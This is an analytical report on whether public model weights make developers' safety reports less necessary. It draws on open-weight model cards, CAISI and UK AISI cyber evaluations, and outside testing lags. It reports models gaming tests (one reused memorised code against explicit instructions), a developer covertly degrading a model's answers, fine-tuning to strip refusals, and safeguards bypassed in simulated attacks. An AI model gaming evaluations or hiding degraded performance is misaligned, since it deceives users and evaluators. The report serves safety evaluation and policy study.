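# Whether public access to model weights makes developer safety reporting less necessary

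## What is in a developer's safety report, and what do published weights give outsiders?

In a safety report, the developer of an AI model describes how it tested the model for dangerous abilities, what safeguards the model has, and its reasons for releasing it. Developers publish these reports under names such as "model card" and "system card". Some developers also publish the model itself as files that anyone can download, so outsiders can test it without asking permission. If outsiders can do the testing, the developer's own report may be less necessary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy debate over whether some downloadable models should meet extra requirements before release or instead be exempt from regulatory reporting.

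### Weights and levels of openness

A language model answers a question by performing a very long series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers it uses in them. During training, a program adjusts the weights over a vast number of examples until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. Someone who has the weights and a program to run them has a complete working copy of the model, but not the examples it learned from.

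Developers can share a model to very different degrees. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels:

| Level | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; the model stays inside the company (Google's Flamingo) |
| Hosted application | Use the model through one app or website (Midjourney v7) |
| Hosted API | Send requests from one's own software to the developer's servers (Anthropic's Claude 4) |
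| Hosted fine-tuning | Train the model further, on the developer's servers (OpenAI's GPT-5) |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run the model anywhere (Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study the training data and code, within the limits of a licence (BigScience's BLOOM) |
| Fully open | The same, with no restrictions on use |

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that most open models are only open-weight, because their developers keep the training code and data private. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with code for running them but not for training them, and with a restrictive licence. People often call any downloadable model "open source", but this is usually wrong. The difference matters for safety reporting because outsiders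 can look up what went into training a fully open model, whereas with an open-weight model they have only the result of the training.

### Five heads of a safety report

Chae and colleagues trace the model card to a 2019 proposal by Margaret Mitchell and others, then at Google. Hugging Face, the website where most developers post open models, later built the idea into its model pages. No common format followed. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared the documents behind five leading models and found large differences: xAI concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack in its document for Grok 4.1, Meta gave space to Llama 4's environmental footprint, and OpenAI published the most extensive safety tests, for GPT-5. The usual contents still fit under five heads:

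- measured capabilities and behaviour
- training
- safeguards
- the reasoning behind release
- known incidents and limits

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows what the entries in a safety report look like. Few developers of open-weight models report in such detail. The two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

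For measured capabilities and behaviour, OpenAI gives pages of test scores. The larger model solved 62.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, at its highest reasoning setting. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it answered 16.8% correctly and 78.2% incorrectly without access to the web. This category also includes tests of dangerous knowledge, such as 350 questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on troubleshooting virology experiments. Anyone with the weights can repeat the tests whose questions are public, but some of the biology questions are private, so outsiders can't repeat those tests.

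The shorter entry on training describes a text-only dataset of "trillions of tokens" (a token is a word or piece of a word) with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI reused a filter from an earlier model, GPT-4o, to remove hazardous material, especially on biosecurity. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. OpenAI also discloses that it put no direct training pressure on the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering, so that others could monitor that text for signs of misbehaviour.

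Model-level safeguards are trained into the weights. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse a wide range of harmful requests and to prioritize the deployer's instructions over the user's. System-level safeguards are added around a hosted model and include filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and bans on abusive accounts. These are not included with the weights, and OpenAI warns that companies using gpt-oss may have to build their own. OpenAI called its gpt-oss report a model card rather than a system card because other people would decide what system the model ends up in.

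OpenAI gives two reasons for releasing gpt-oss. First, it reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence, including tests on versions the company had deliberately trained to be dangerous, and concluded that the model stayed below the company's "High" risk threshold in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity. Second, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biological tests, so OpenAI judged that the release was unlikely to advance what open models could do in biology.

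According to the card, both models invent facts more often than o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of the time, and are worse at stopping users from overriding the deployer's instructions. Their chains of thought can contain language that breaks OpenAI's safety policies, so the company advises against showing them to users unfiltered. OpenAI published the card at launch, so it could report weaknesses found in testing but not incidents from public use.

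### What a holder of the weights can do

The provider of a hosted model sees users' requests and can block some of them, close accounts or change the model at any time. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, reviewed open weights in 2024 and found that developers who publish weights give up control over users and can no longer see what they do.

Running the model unobserved has practical advantages for testers. They can send a thousand requests for help with a cyberattack without losing an account, and no provider limits how many requests they make. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such limits on a public hosted service can leave testers with too few results for sound statistics, and that the provider's guardrails can hide how capable the underlying model is. A hospital or bank can also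 test the model on confidential records without sending them to anyone, though the same privacy protects people who want to misuse the model.

A downloaded model also stays the same. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not have recalled. Their concern is risk, which the reversal reduced, but it also prevented outsiders from repeating the evaluators' tests on the withdrawn version. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists fixed versions among the things that can make evaluations of open-weight models reproducible.

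The weights also let a tester examine the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues grade access to a model by depth. With black-box access, a tester sends in text and reads the answer. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and may include limited fine-tuning. With white-box access, a tester can read and alter the model's internal state while it works, and train the model in any way. Attacks that act on the internals have exposed dangerous abilities that questioning alone missed. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, which developers of closed models rarely grant to outsiders.

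Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, is the most consequential of these powers. It can adapt a model to a neglected language or remove its refusals. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Testers need this power too. They learn little from a refusal about whether the model could have helped, so good elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do, often starts by removing refusals. Malicious fine-tuning trains the model to be as dangerous as possible in order to estimate the worst case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such analysis as necessary for any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model. Some hosted services also offer fine-tuning, but the provider can inspect the training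 examples and reject them.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to a model from information about it. Their category of information includes the make-up of the training data, the deployed system's settings, the developer's internal test results and the details of its safeguards. Publishing weights gives everyone nearly the deepest access on their scale but, by itself, none of that information.

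### The hardware

Anyone can download published weights, but not everyone has the hardware to run them. The smaller gpt-oss model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good home computer has, and the larger one fits on a single data-centre chip with 80. The largest open-weight models need far more. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights, which fill about two terabytes at 16 bits each. Moonshot also publishes a compressed 4-bit version of around 500 gigabytes, and the model needs further memory to run. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, a setup guide for a widely used program that runs models, puts the total at about 640 gigabytes, or eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. One server can hold all eight, with 1,128 gigabytes of memory between them, according to *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the computing centre Discoverer.

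Testers can rent such machines. In July 2026 the cloud company Hyperstack ran Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, on 32 older H100 chips at $64 an hour, or roughly $1,500 a day. A funded laboratory can afford a week of tests at that price, but few individuals can. Full fine-tuning costs more than running the model because the training program must keep several extra numbers in memory for every weight it changes.

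### Who the outside testers are

One group is academic and non-profit researchers, including university laboratories and organisations such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own. They are rewarded for publishing, or for raising a warning that the public and the field heed, and they choose their subjects accordingly. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. These researchers have no obligation to test the next model, or to test it for the hazards that a safety report would cover.

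Government institutes have a different purpose, which is to tell their own governments how a model could affect national security and public safety. The two most relevant here are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre at the standards agency NIST. NIST's newest notices call the centre CAISSI. Governments can also draw on classified intelligence about threats, which developers do not have.

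Security firms sell testing, filters and advice to companies that want to use AI models. They have a commercial reason to quickly examine any model their customers are about to install, and striking results also help them advertise their services.

The groups overlap. Casper and colleagues include university researchers, non-profit staff, four people from UK AISI and one from a security company. Each group also works with closed models when a developer invites it, but may get little time. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and the non-profit Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the European Union's code of practice for AI developers treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. A tester who downloads the weights has no deadline, but usually cannot start until the model is public.

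### Three versions of the claim

In this debate, substitution means that outside testing supplies what a developer's safety report would, so the developer can publish a shorter report or none. People who say that open weights reduce the need for reporting may be making any of three claims.

The boldest claim is that published weights make the developer's safety report redundant. For this to be true, outsiders would have to cover all five topics soon enough after release, and reliably enough, that their readers would lose nothing without the developer's account.

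A more modest claim is that public weights make parts of the report redundant. A developer might leave out scores that anyone can reproduce but still have to explain how it trained the model and why it released it. Anyone making this claim has to argue it separately for each part of the report, and the answer may depend on the model, because thousands of people may examine a famous release while nobody examines an obscure one. Bengio and colleagues say that open weights make it more likely that someone will find a harmful flaw, but that "this is not guaranteed".

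On the third view, outside testing only adds to the report, and developers should not cut anything from the report because of it. Casper and colleagues lean toward this view when they call for openness about research, methods and evaluations, "not just weights". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) do too. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, they judge assessments based on public information and public products to be "valuable but insufficient". They are writing about the most advanced developers, many of which keep their weights private, so their argument applies only partly to models with published weights. The auditors they propose would examine a model's internals, its training process and records of how the company makes decisions, and would interview staff. Publishing the weights gives everyone access to the model's internals, but not to the training process, the records or the staff.

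## Why might public weights make the developer's report less necessary?

People who defend open weights usually argue that a technology becomes safer when anyone can examine it. They rarely discuss what this means for safety reports. The argument that public weights make the developer's report less necessary starts from their claim and adds several assumptions.

### Who makes the case

Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* acknowledges that people can abuse open models, but argues that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". More than 1,800 people have signed it, including the security expert Bruce Schneier and senior people from Meta and Mistral, two developers of open-weight models.

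In a 2024 letter accompanying one of Meta's Llama releases, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg compared open models with Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) recounts the letter's argument that open models could be safer than closed ones.

The argument returned in July 2026, when some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Meta, Mistral, Nvidia and Hugging Face, wrote in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) that open weights let a broad community find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, while closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison counted 235 signatories by early August,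 including OpenAI but not Anthropic.

Provos (2026), writing as a user, argues in *The Case For Open-Weight Models And Why We Can't Trust Frontier Labs* that companies should run their products on open-weight models because they can inspect these models and keep using the same version indefinitely.

None of these arguments is a call for developers to stop reporting. The July letter does not mention safety reports. Mozilla's signatories wanted transparency as well as access, and Hugging Face (2026) links regulatory review and public accountability to transparency about a model's architecture, training and evaluation. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, say one benefit of openness is that outsiders can catch discrepancies between a developer's claims and a model's behaviour. Outsiders can do this only if the developer has made claims about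 the model.

### The argument in premises

To get from "more people can test the model" to "the developer need not report", one has to accept five premises:

- Outsiders can run the tests that the developer could run.
- Enough of them do so.
- They publish in time for people who are deciding whether to use the model or how to guard against it.
- Their results are at least as trustworthy as the developer's.
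- Whatever they cannot learn from the weights matters little.

All five conditions must hold for whatever the developer drops, whether that is one part of the report, such as the test scores, or the whole report.

The argument fits GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, because a reader would have learned more about some of the model's abilities and safeguards from outside testers than from Z.ai. Z.ai published no results on the model's hacking abilities, its refusals, or its resistance to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model will read. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers all three. Z.ai also placed the model roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but on CAISI's private software-engineering test it was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

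But CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model available at its release, so it was an obvious model to test. Each premise is empirical and can be true of one model and false of another. One can check them by counting the days before outside results appear, listing the hazards testers examined, and repeating their tests. On timing, Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* welcomes the chance for researchers to stress-test open models, but warns that the dangers may become clear only after a major misuse.

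The premise about what outsiders cannot learn is harder to check because it depends on who is reading. Someone choosing a model to summarise meetings may care only about how well it does that. A regulator may also want to know what the developer saw in testing and chose to accept. When Anthropic launched its closed model Fable 5 in June 2026, it said in the system card that it would covertly make the model less effective on requests aimed at building frontier language models. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, it switched within days to a fallback that users could see. Provos complains that customers could not detect the hidden version. The public knew about it because Anthropic had disclosed it. A developer could train similar behaviour into weights that it publishes, and testers who did not know what to look for could easily miss something that affects three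 requests in ten thousand.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, objected to the July letter partly because its signatories assumed the answers to empirical questions. He disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years. He wanted mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Outsiders cannot run those tests if they get the weights only at release. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the letter's signatories build or sell open ones, so both sides have a commercial interest in the answer.

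### What a tester gains from public weights

The most basic benefit of public weights is that nobody needs permission or a contract to use the model, whereas the provider of a closed model may refuse suspicious-looking requests even from people with a good reason for them. Hugging Face had requests refused in July 2026 while investigating a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), the guardrails on commercial models blocked its requests for help analysing the attack, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face was responding to an incident rather than testing a model, but safety testers have to send models the same kind of material.

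The developer also cannot veto what testers publish about a model with public weights. Someone who tests a closed model under contract may have to show the company a draft or leave things out. CAISI did not need Z.ai's consent to report that GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop working attacks on software.

Outsiders can repeat tests on downloaded weights because the version stays fixed. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) describes a team that tested ChatGPT's mathematical ability through its website. The team could not find out exactly which version was answering or adjust the setting that controls how random the answers are. A developer can also withdraw a closed model. In June 2026, days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic temporarily disabled it and another new model, Mythos 5, for all customers following a US export-control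 order. Outsiders could not have finished or repeated a test of either model while it was disabled, but they could have continued testing an open-weight model they had already downloaded.

Provos also points out that testers who run the weights can keep all the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which helps them understand a result. Providers of closed models increasingly summarise or withhold this reasoning.

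### What researchers do with the weights

Some research methods are impossible without the weights. Miller and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried to find out how much researchers use these methods. They chose eight families of open models released between 2019 and April 2024, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, and searched a large database for papers that named them in the title or abstract. They reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers for each family and kept only those in which researchers used the model in a way that wholly or largely depended on having the weights, rather than just prompting it. Of the 516 distinct papers, 242 met this criterion.

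The team sorted the uses into seven kinds. Many papers involved more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Use | What it involves | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training the model further for a particular task or field | 67% |
| Examination | Analysing the weights and the model's internal processes | 27% |
| Compression | Shrinking the model so that it runs on less hardware | 27% |
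| Modification | Other changes, for example to efficiency or behaviour | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Expanding the model's general knowledge with a large body of text | 8% |
| Combination | Merging models or parts of models | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measuring how models run on different devices | 1% |

For comparison, Miller and colleagues reviewed 203 papers on closed models and found 137 that had used one (200 and 135 without duplicates). In the 129 that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, researchers did almost nothing except prompt the models. In the other eight, they fine-tuned an older OpenAI model through the company's own service, and Miller's team found these papers only by searching specifically for them.

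Some work on open models was safety research that nobody could do through a chat window. One group designed images that controlled a model's output more than 80% of the time. Another found that minor edits to one layer could make a model give harmful answers on subjects including biotechnology and finance.

The counts support the premise that outsiders can test deeply. They are weaker evidence that outsiders will test for danger, because Miller and colleagues classified papers by technique, not purpose. Many of their examples involve improving a model at chemistry, Spanish or reports on chest X-rays. Much safety testing also needs only prompts, and some deeper work is possible on closed models. In one of the eight fine-tuning papers, researchers used OpenAI's service to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with a handful of training examples.

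The study's search results also suggest that researchers pay much more attention to some models than others. Meta's Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3 both came out in April 2024. When the team searched for Llama 3 in January 2025, it found 226 papers that named it in the title or abstract and had at least two citations. The search for Phi-3 three months earlier had found 11. The later date helped Llama 3, but probably does not explain a twentyfold difference. Both models came from large American companies, and a small developer's model could attract even less interest.

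### The comparison with open-source software

Programmers say that "many eyes make all bugs shallow", meaning that if enough people read a program's source code, someone will spot each mistake. Zuckerberg and the signatories of the July letter appeal to the record of open-source software. Nobel and colleagues accept part of the comparison. Anyone can attack an open-weight model, look for prejudice in its answers and publish what they find, while a closed company has fewer testers, who often keep their findings private.

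The comparison with open-source software is weaker here because weights are harder to read than source code. Programmers write code that other programmers can follow, so a reader can find the faulty line, work out why it is wrong and send the maintainers a correction. Nobody chose a model's weights to have particular meanings. A tester can show that a model gives a bad answer, but usually cannot identify the weights responsible or the training examples that produced those weights. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". The habit may come from formal Nigerian English in the training data, but outsiders can only guess without seeing the data. They also cannot easily send back a correction. A company that finds a flaw in an open-weight model may have to ask the original developer to fix it, much as it would with a closed model.

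Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from a company that makes code-security tools, goes further, arguing that analysts can take an ordinary program apart and establish what it does, even without the source code, but have no comparable method for a model. They therefore cannot reliably find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The security blog flyingpenguin replied in *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* that every existing method of detecting backdoors requires access to the model, so publishing the weights is what makes an audit possible. It cited Anthropic's probes, which detected such behaviour from a model's internal signals and scored above 99% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. But Anthropic had built those backdoored models itself, so it could check the probes' answers.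 Someone examining another developer's model does not know whether it contains a backdoor. Having the weights makes it possible to search for one, but failing to find one does not prove that the model has none.

Other critics focus on how the model was made. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes weights as "only the finished artifact", but it overstates the case by saying that outsiders can only observe outputs, since more than a quarter of the papers in CSET's sample examined models' internals. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, is more careful in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026). He uses the term "open distribution" for a situation where people can run the model but still cannot see what it learned from or why it behaves as it does. Outside scrutiny may therefore replace some of a developer's test results, but it is a poor replacement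 for the developer's account of training.

### Deep testing by agreement

Outsiders can also test a model in depth without its weights being public. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with three closed American models: Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. To measure the closed models' full capabilities, it used versions with the system-level safeguards switched off. The public cannot get these versions, so the companies must have cooperated. NTIA describes other arrangements, in which a developer gives the weights only to vetted researchers, or widens access in stages so that risks can be found along the way. A developer that wants outside testing could therefore invite testers instead of releasing the weights publicly, which it can never undo.

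CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 gives this objection some support. CAISI downloaded the weights to its own servers but left the model's trained-in refusals in place, as it did with the closed models. It made little use of the extra power the weights gave it in this assessment.

A developer cannot choose who examines a model with public weights, but it can refuse outsiders access to a closed model or attach conditions. A government testing centre may get a version without safeguards, but a graduate student probably will not. Miller and colleagues observe that developers of closed models have reasons to keep access narrow, including fear of exposing trade secrets. While they were writing their study, OpenAI halved the amount of data that researchers could upload for fine-tuning, from one gigabyte to 512 megabytes. Even favoured testers may get only a few days with a model, and METR has reviewed a developer's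 safety work under a nondisclosure agreement.

The examiners may still need the developer's help. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with the settings Z.ai recommended and used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Without the prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published test results to check that it had installed the model correctly. If Z.ai had published no scores, CAISI would have needed another way to check the installation.

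## How soon after release do outside test results arrive?

A developer can test a model for months before releasing it and publish the results on release day. Outside testers of an open-weight model usually start that day. The lag is the number of days from a model's release to the publication of an outside result. If it is long, the findings come too late for people who are choosing a model or preparing defences against it. Some developers offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights days or weeks later, so an outside result can arrive after the launch but before anyone can download the model.

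### CAISI's lags

CAISI has assessed at least eight leading Chinese open-weight models since September 2025, which makes it the easiest tester to follow over time. The last column of the table shows the number of days from each model's release to the publication of its assessment.

| Model | Released | CAISI published | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 11 + 28 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 31 + 30 = 253 |
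| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 3 + 30 + 31 + 31 + 30 = 125 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 10 + 30 = 40 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 24 + 12 = 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Probably after 5 March 2026 | 1 May 2026 | At most 26 + 30 + 1 = 57 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 14 + 17 = 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 (service only) | 23 July 2026 | 23 − 16 = 7 |
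| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 (service only) | 17 September 2026 | 17 + 17 = 34 |

NIST gives the launch date for GLM-5.3, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, gives the date of CAISI's assessment. The entry for DeepSeek V4 Pro is uncertain because CAISI tested the model in April 2026 but did not state when DeepSeek released it. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's figures put the model level with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March, so V4 Pro probably came out after that and the lag may have been much shorter than 57 days.

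Most of the fall from 253 days to about a month comes from the first report. CAISI took its present form only in June 2025, when R1 was more than four months old, and it then assessed three DeepSeek models together. The newest, V3.1, had been out for 40 days. Since then the lag has usually been about a month, and the one clear exception was a partial test of Kimi K3 that CAISI ran jointly with UK AISI. This is too little evidence to show that CAISI is steadily getting faster.

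The table also can't show how long it takes for an ordinary open-weight model to be tested, because the institutes pick models they expect to matter. UK AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for its own tests because each was a candidate for the open-weight model with the strongest hacking ability when it was released. Models that nobody tests aren't in the table because they have no lag to measure.

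Some of the lag comes after testing is finished. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after its release, and published the results nine days later. During those nine days, the US government could use the results, but companies running the model could not.

Security firms can be faster. Graphistry and Semgrep had both evaluated GLM-5.2 within nine days of its release, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, took 108 days. In its note of 2 October, the institute compared GLM-5.2 with two Claude models and concluded that, at the time of the tests, the ability to write advanced attack code had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. The note was accurate for GLM-5.2, but Z.ai had already published the weights of its successor, GLM-5.3. When the institute tested that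 model, it found it much stronger, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Outside scores for ordinary abilities can arrive on the day a model is released. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, includes a software-engineering score measured by the company Proximal and dated 14 August, the day of the launch. Developers want such scores because they help sell coding models, but developers have less reason to arrange tests of how easily a model helps criminals.

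### Kimi K3: tested before the weights came out

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested the hosted model and published a preliminary assessment of its hacking abilities on 23 July, seven days after the launch and four days before the weights were due.

The institutes first used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task concerns a known flaw in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model has to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. The model earns credit in stages. An early stage is crashing the program, and later ones include reading and writing memory that should be out of reach and taking control of what the program does next. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run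 any code on the target.

K3 reached arbitrary code execution in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average. K3's overall score was 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and the institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had directed it to and given it initial access. They also warned that the simulation is easier to attack than a real network, because nobody defends it, there is no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers built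 in a route for the attack.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The main obstacle to testing was the hosting arrangement. The institutes ran only some of their hacking tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not explain further. They had to estimate K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, and the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models. They published no results on biology or agent hijacking, both of which CAISI had covered for GLM-5.2. They also reported no malicious fine-tuning, which testers can rarely do on a hosted service.

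UK AISI planned to do more testing after the weights came out, using the tests it had run on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These include short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty and simulated networks.

Because Moonshot launched the service before releasing the weights, a warning from the testers could still affect the release. If K3 had matched the strongest models, Moonshot could have postponed releasing the weights, and companies would have had a few days to prepare. But the testers had this time only because of Moonshot's schedule, and publishing a result four days before the deadline left little time for anyone to check it or act on it.

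### GLM-5.3: two weeks' delay

Z.ai deliberately created a similar window when it launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, saying it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai attributed the delay to the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights. Z.ai gave early access to selected partners and planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users.

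Z.ai published a good deal about the model's capabilities. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws and confirm they are real, just above the 83.8% Z.ai reported for Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model. It did worse at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5. Z.ai also opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, as eWeek reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

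Z.ai published less about safety. It told the press that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training comes with the weights. The model card describes in detail how Z.ai ran its capability tests, including the time limits and the websites the model could reach. It contains no results from tests of the safeguards and no account of what the company learned during the two weeks of evaluation.

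NIST says the weights were released two weeks after the launch, which would be 28 August, but *GLM-5.3*, a technical write-up by noze, gives the date as 25 August. CAISI's assessment came out on 17 September, 34 days after the launch and 20 to 23 days after the weights. In this case, the US government had published nothing about the model before its weights were released.

CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. If anything, Z.ai had understated the model's ability to write exploits. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, or 8.7 points out of 16, while CAISI measured about 9.8 points, or 61%. Both figures pool three attempts at each task.

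Until then, the public debate relied heavily on Z.ai's own scores. On 17 August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably make attacks much more common or serious, and linked to Z.ai's launch page. Later that month the article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, because a rival model, Kimi K3, had not achieved arbitrary code execution on any ExploitBench task in an outside test. Z.ai's scores were a better guide to GLM-5.3 than that test. When Japan's institute ran the same 41 tasks on GLM-5.3, the model achieved arbitrary code execution in seven and, in an eighth, gained control of which instruction the program would run next.

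### Why the lag matters more once copies are in circulation

A late finding about a hosted model can still help every user, because the provider can fix the model for all of them at once. Nobody can recall published weights, so a late finding about an open-weight model protects only the people who hear about it and act on it, and it may also be useful to people who want to misuse the model.

The number of copies can grow quickly before outside test results arrive. Hugging Face has shown 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month, along with 37 compressed versions. That rate would produce about 270,000 downloads in 20 days. The number of users may be lower, since one person or program may download the files repeatedly, and the month shown may not have been the first after release.

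The same delay therefore matters more for a popular model. CAISI found that, a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. The 36-day wait for an assessment of K2 Thinking left far fewer people uninformed than the same wait would have for gpt-oss.

Information about safeguards can arrive even later. Fasano and colleagues published their tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September, 46 days after the launch. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai's model card contains no safeguard results that contradict the finding. A company that installed GLM-5.3 in late August, relying on Z.ai's statement that it had strengthened the safeguards, would have run the model for about a month before these results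 were published.

Late results are still useful for defence. Japan's institute proposes that companies use them to help decide which software flaws to fix first. If the results show that an open-weight model can exploit a particular flaw, a company can check whether it runs the affected software and whether outsiders can reach that software. The institute has not tested whether this improves companies' decisions.

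### First results and later ones

The first published test of a model usually covers one kind of risk. CAISI's September assessment of GLM-5.3 covered hacking. By 29 October, 76 days after the model's launch, the AI security firm Irregular had published tests of different skills and of the model's willingness to follow rules. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported the results that day.

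Irregular gave the released GLM-5.3 model 13 simulated attacks, each with several stages that depended on one another. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code memorised from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model may have detected changes to code it had memorised, which is easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar software. It repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when the researchers explicitly told it not to.

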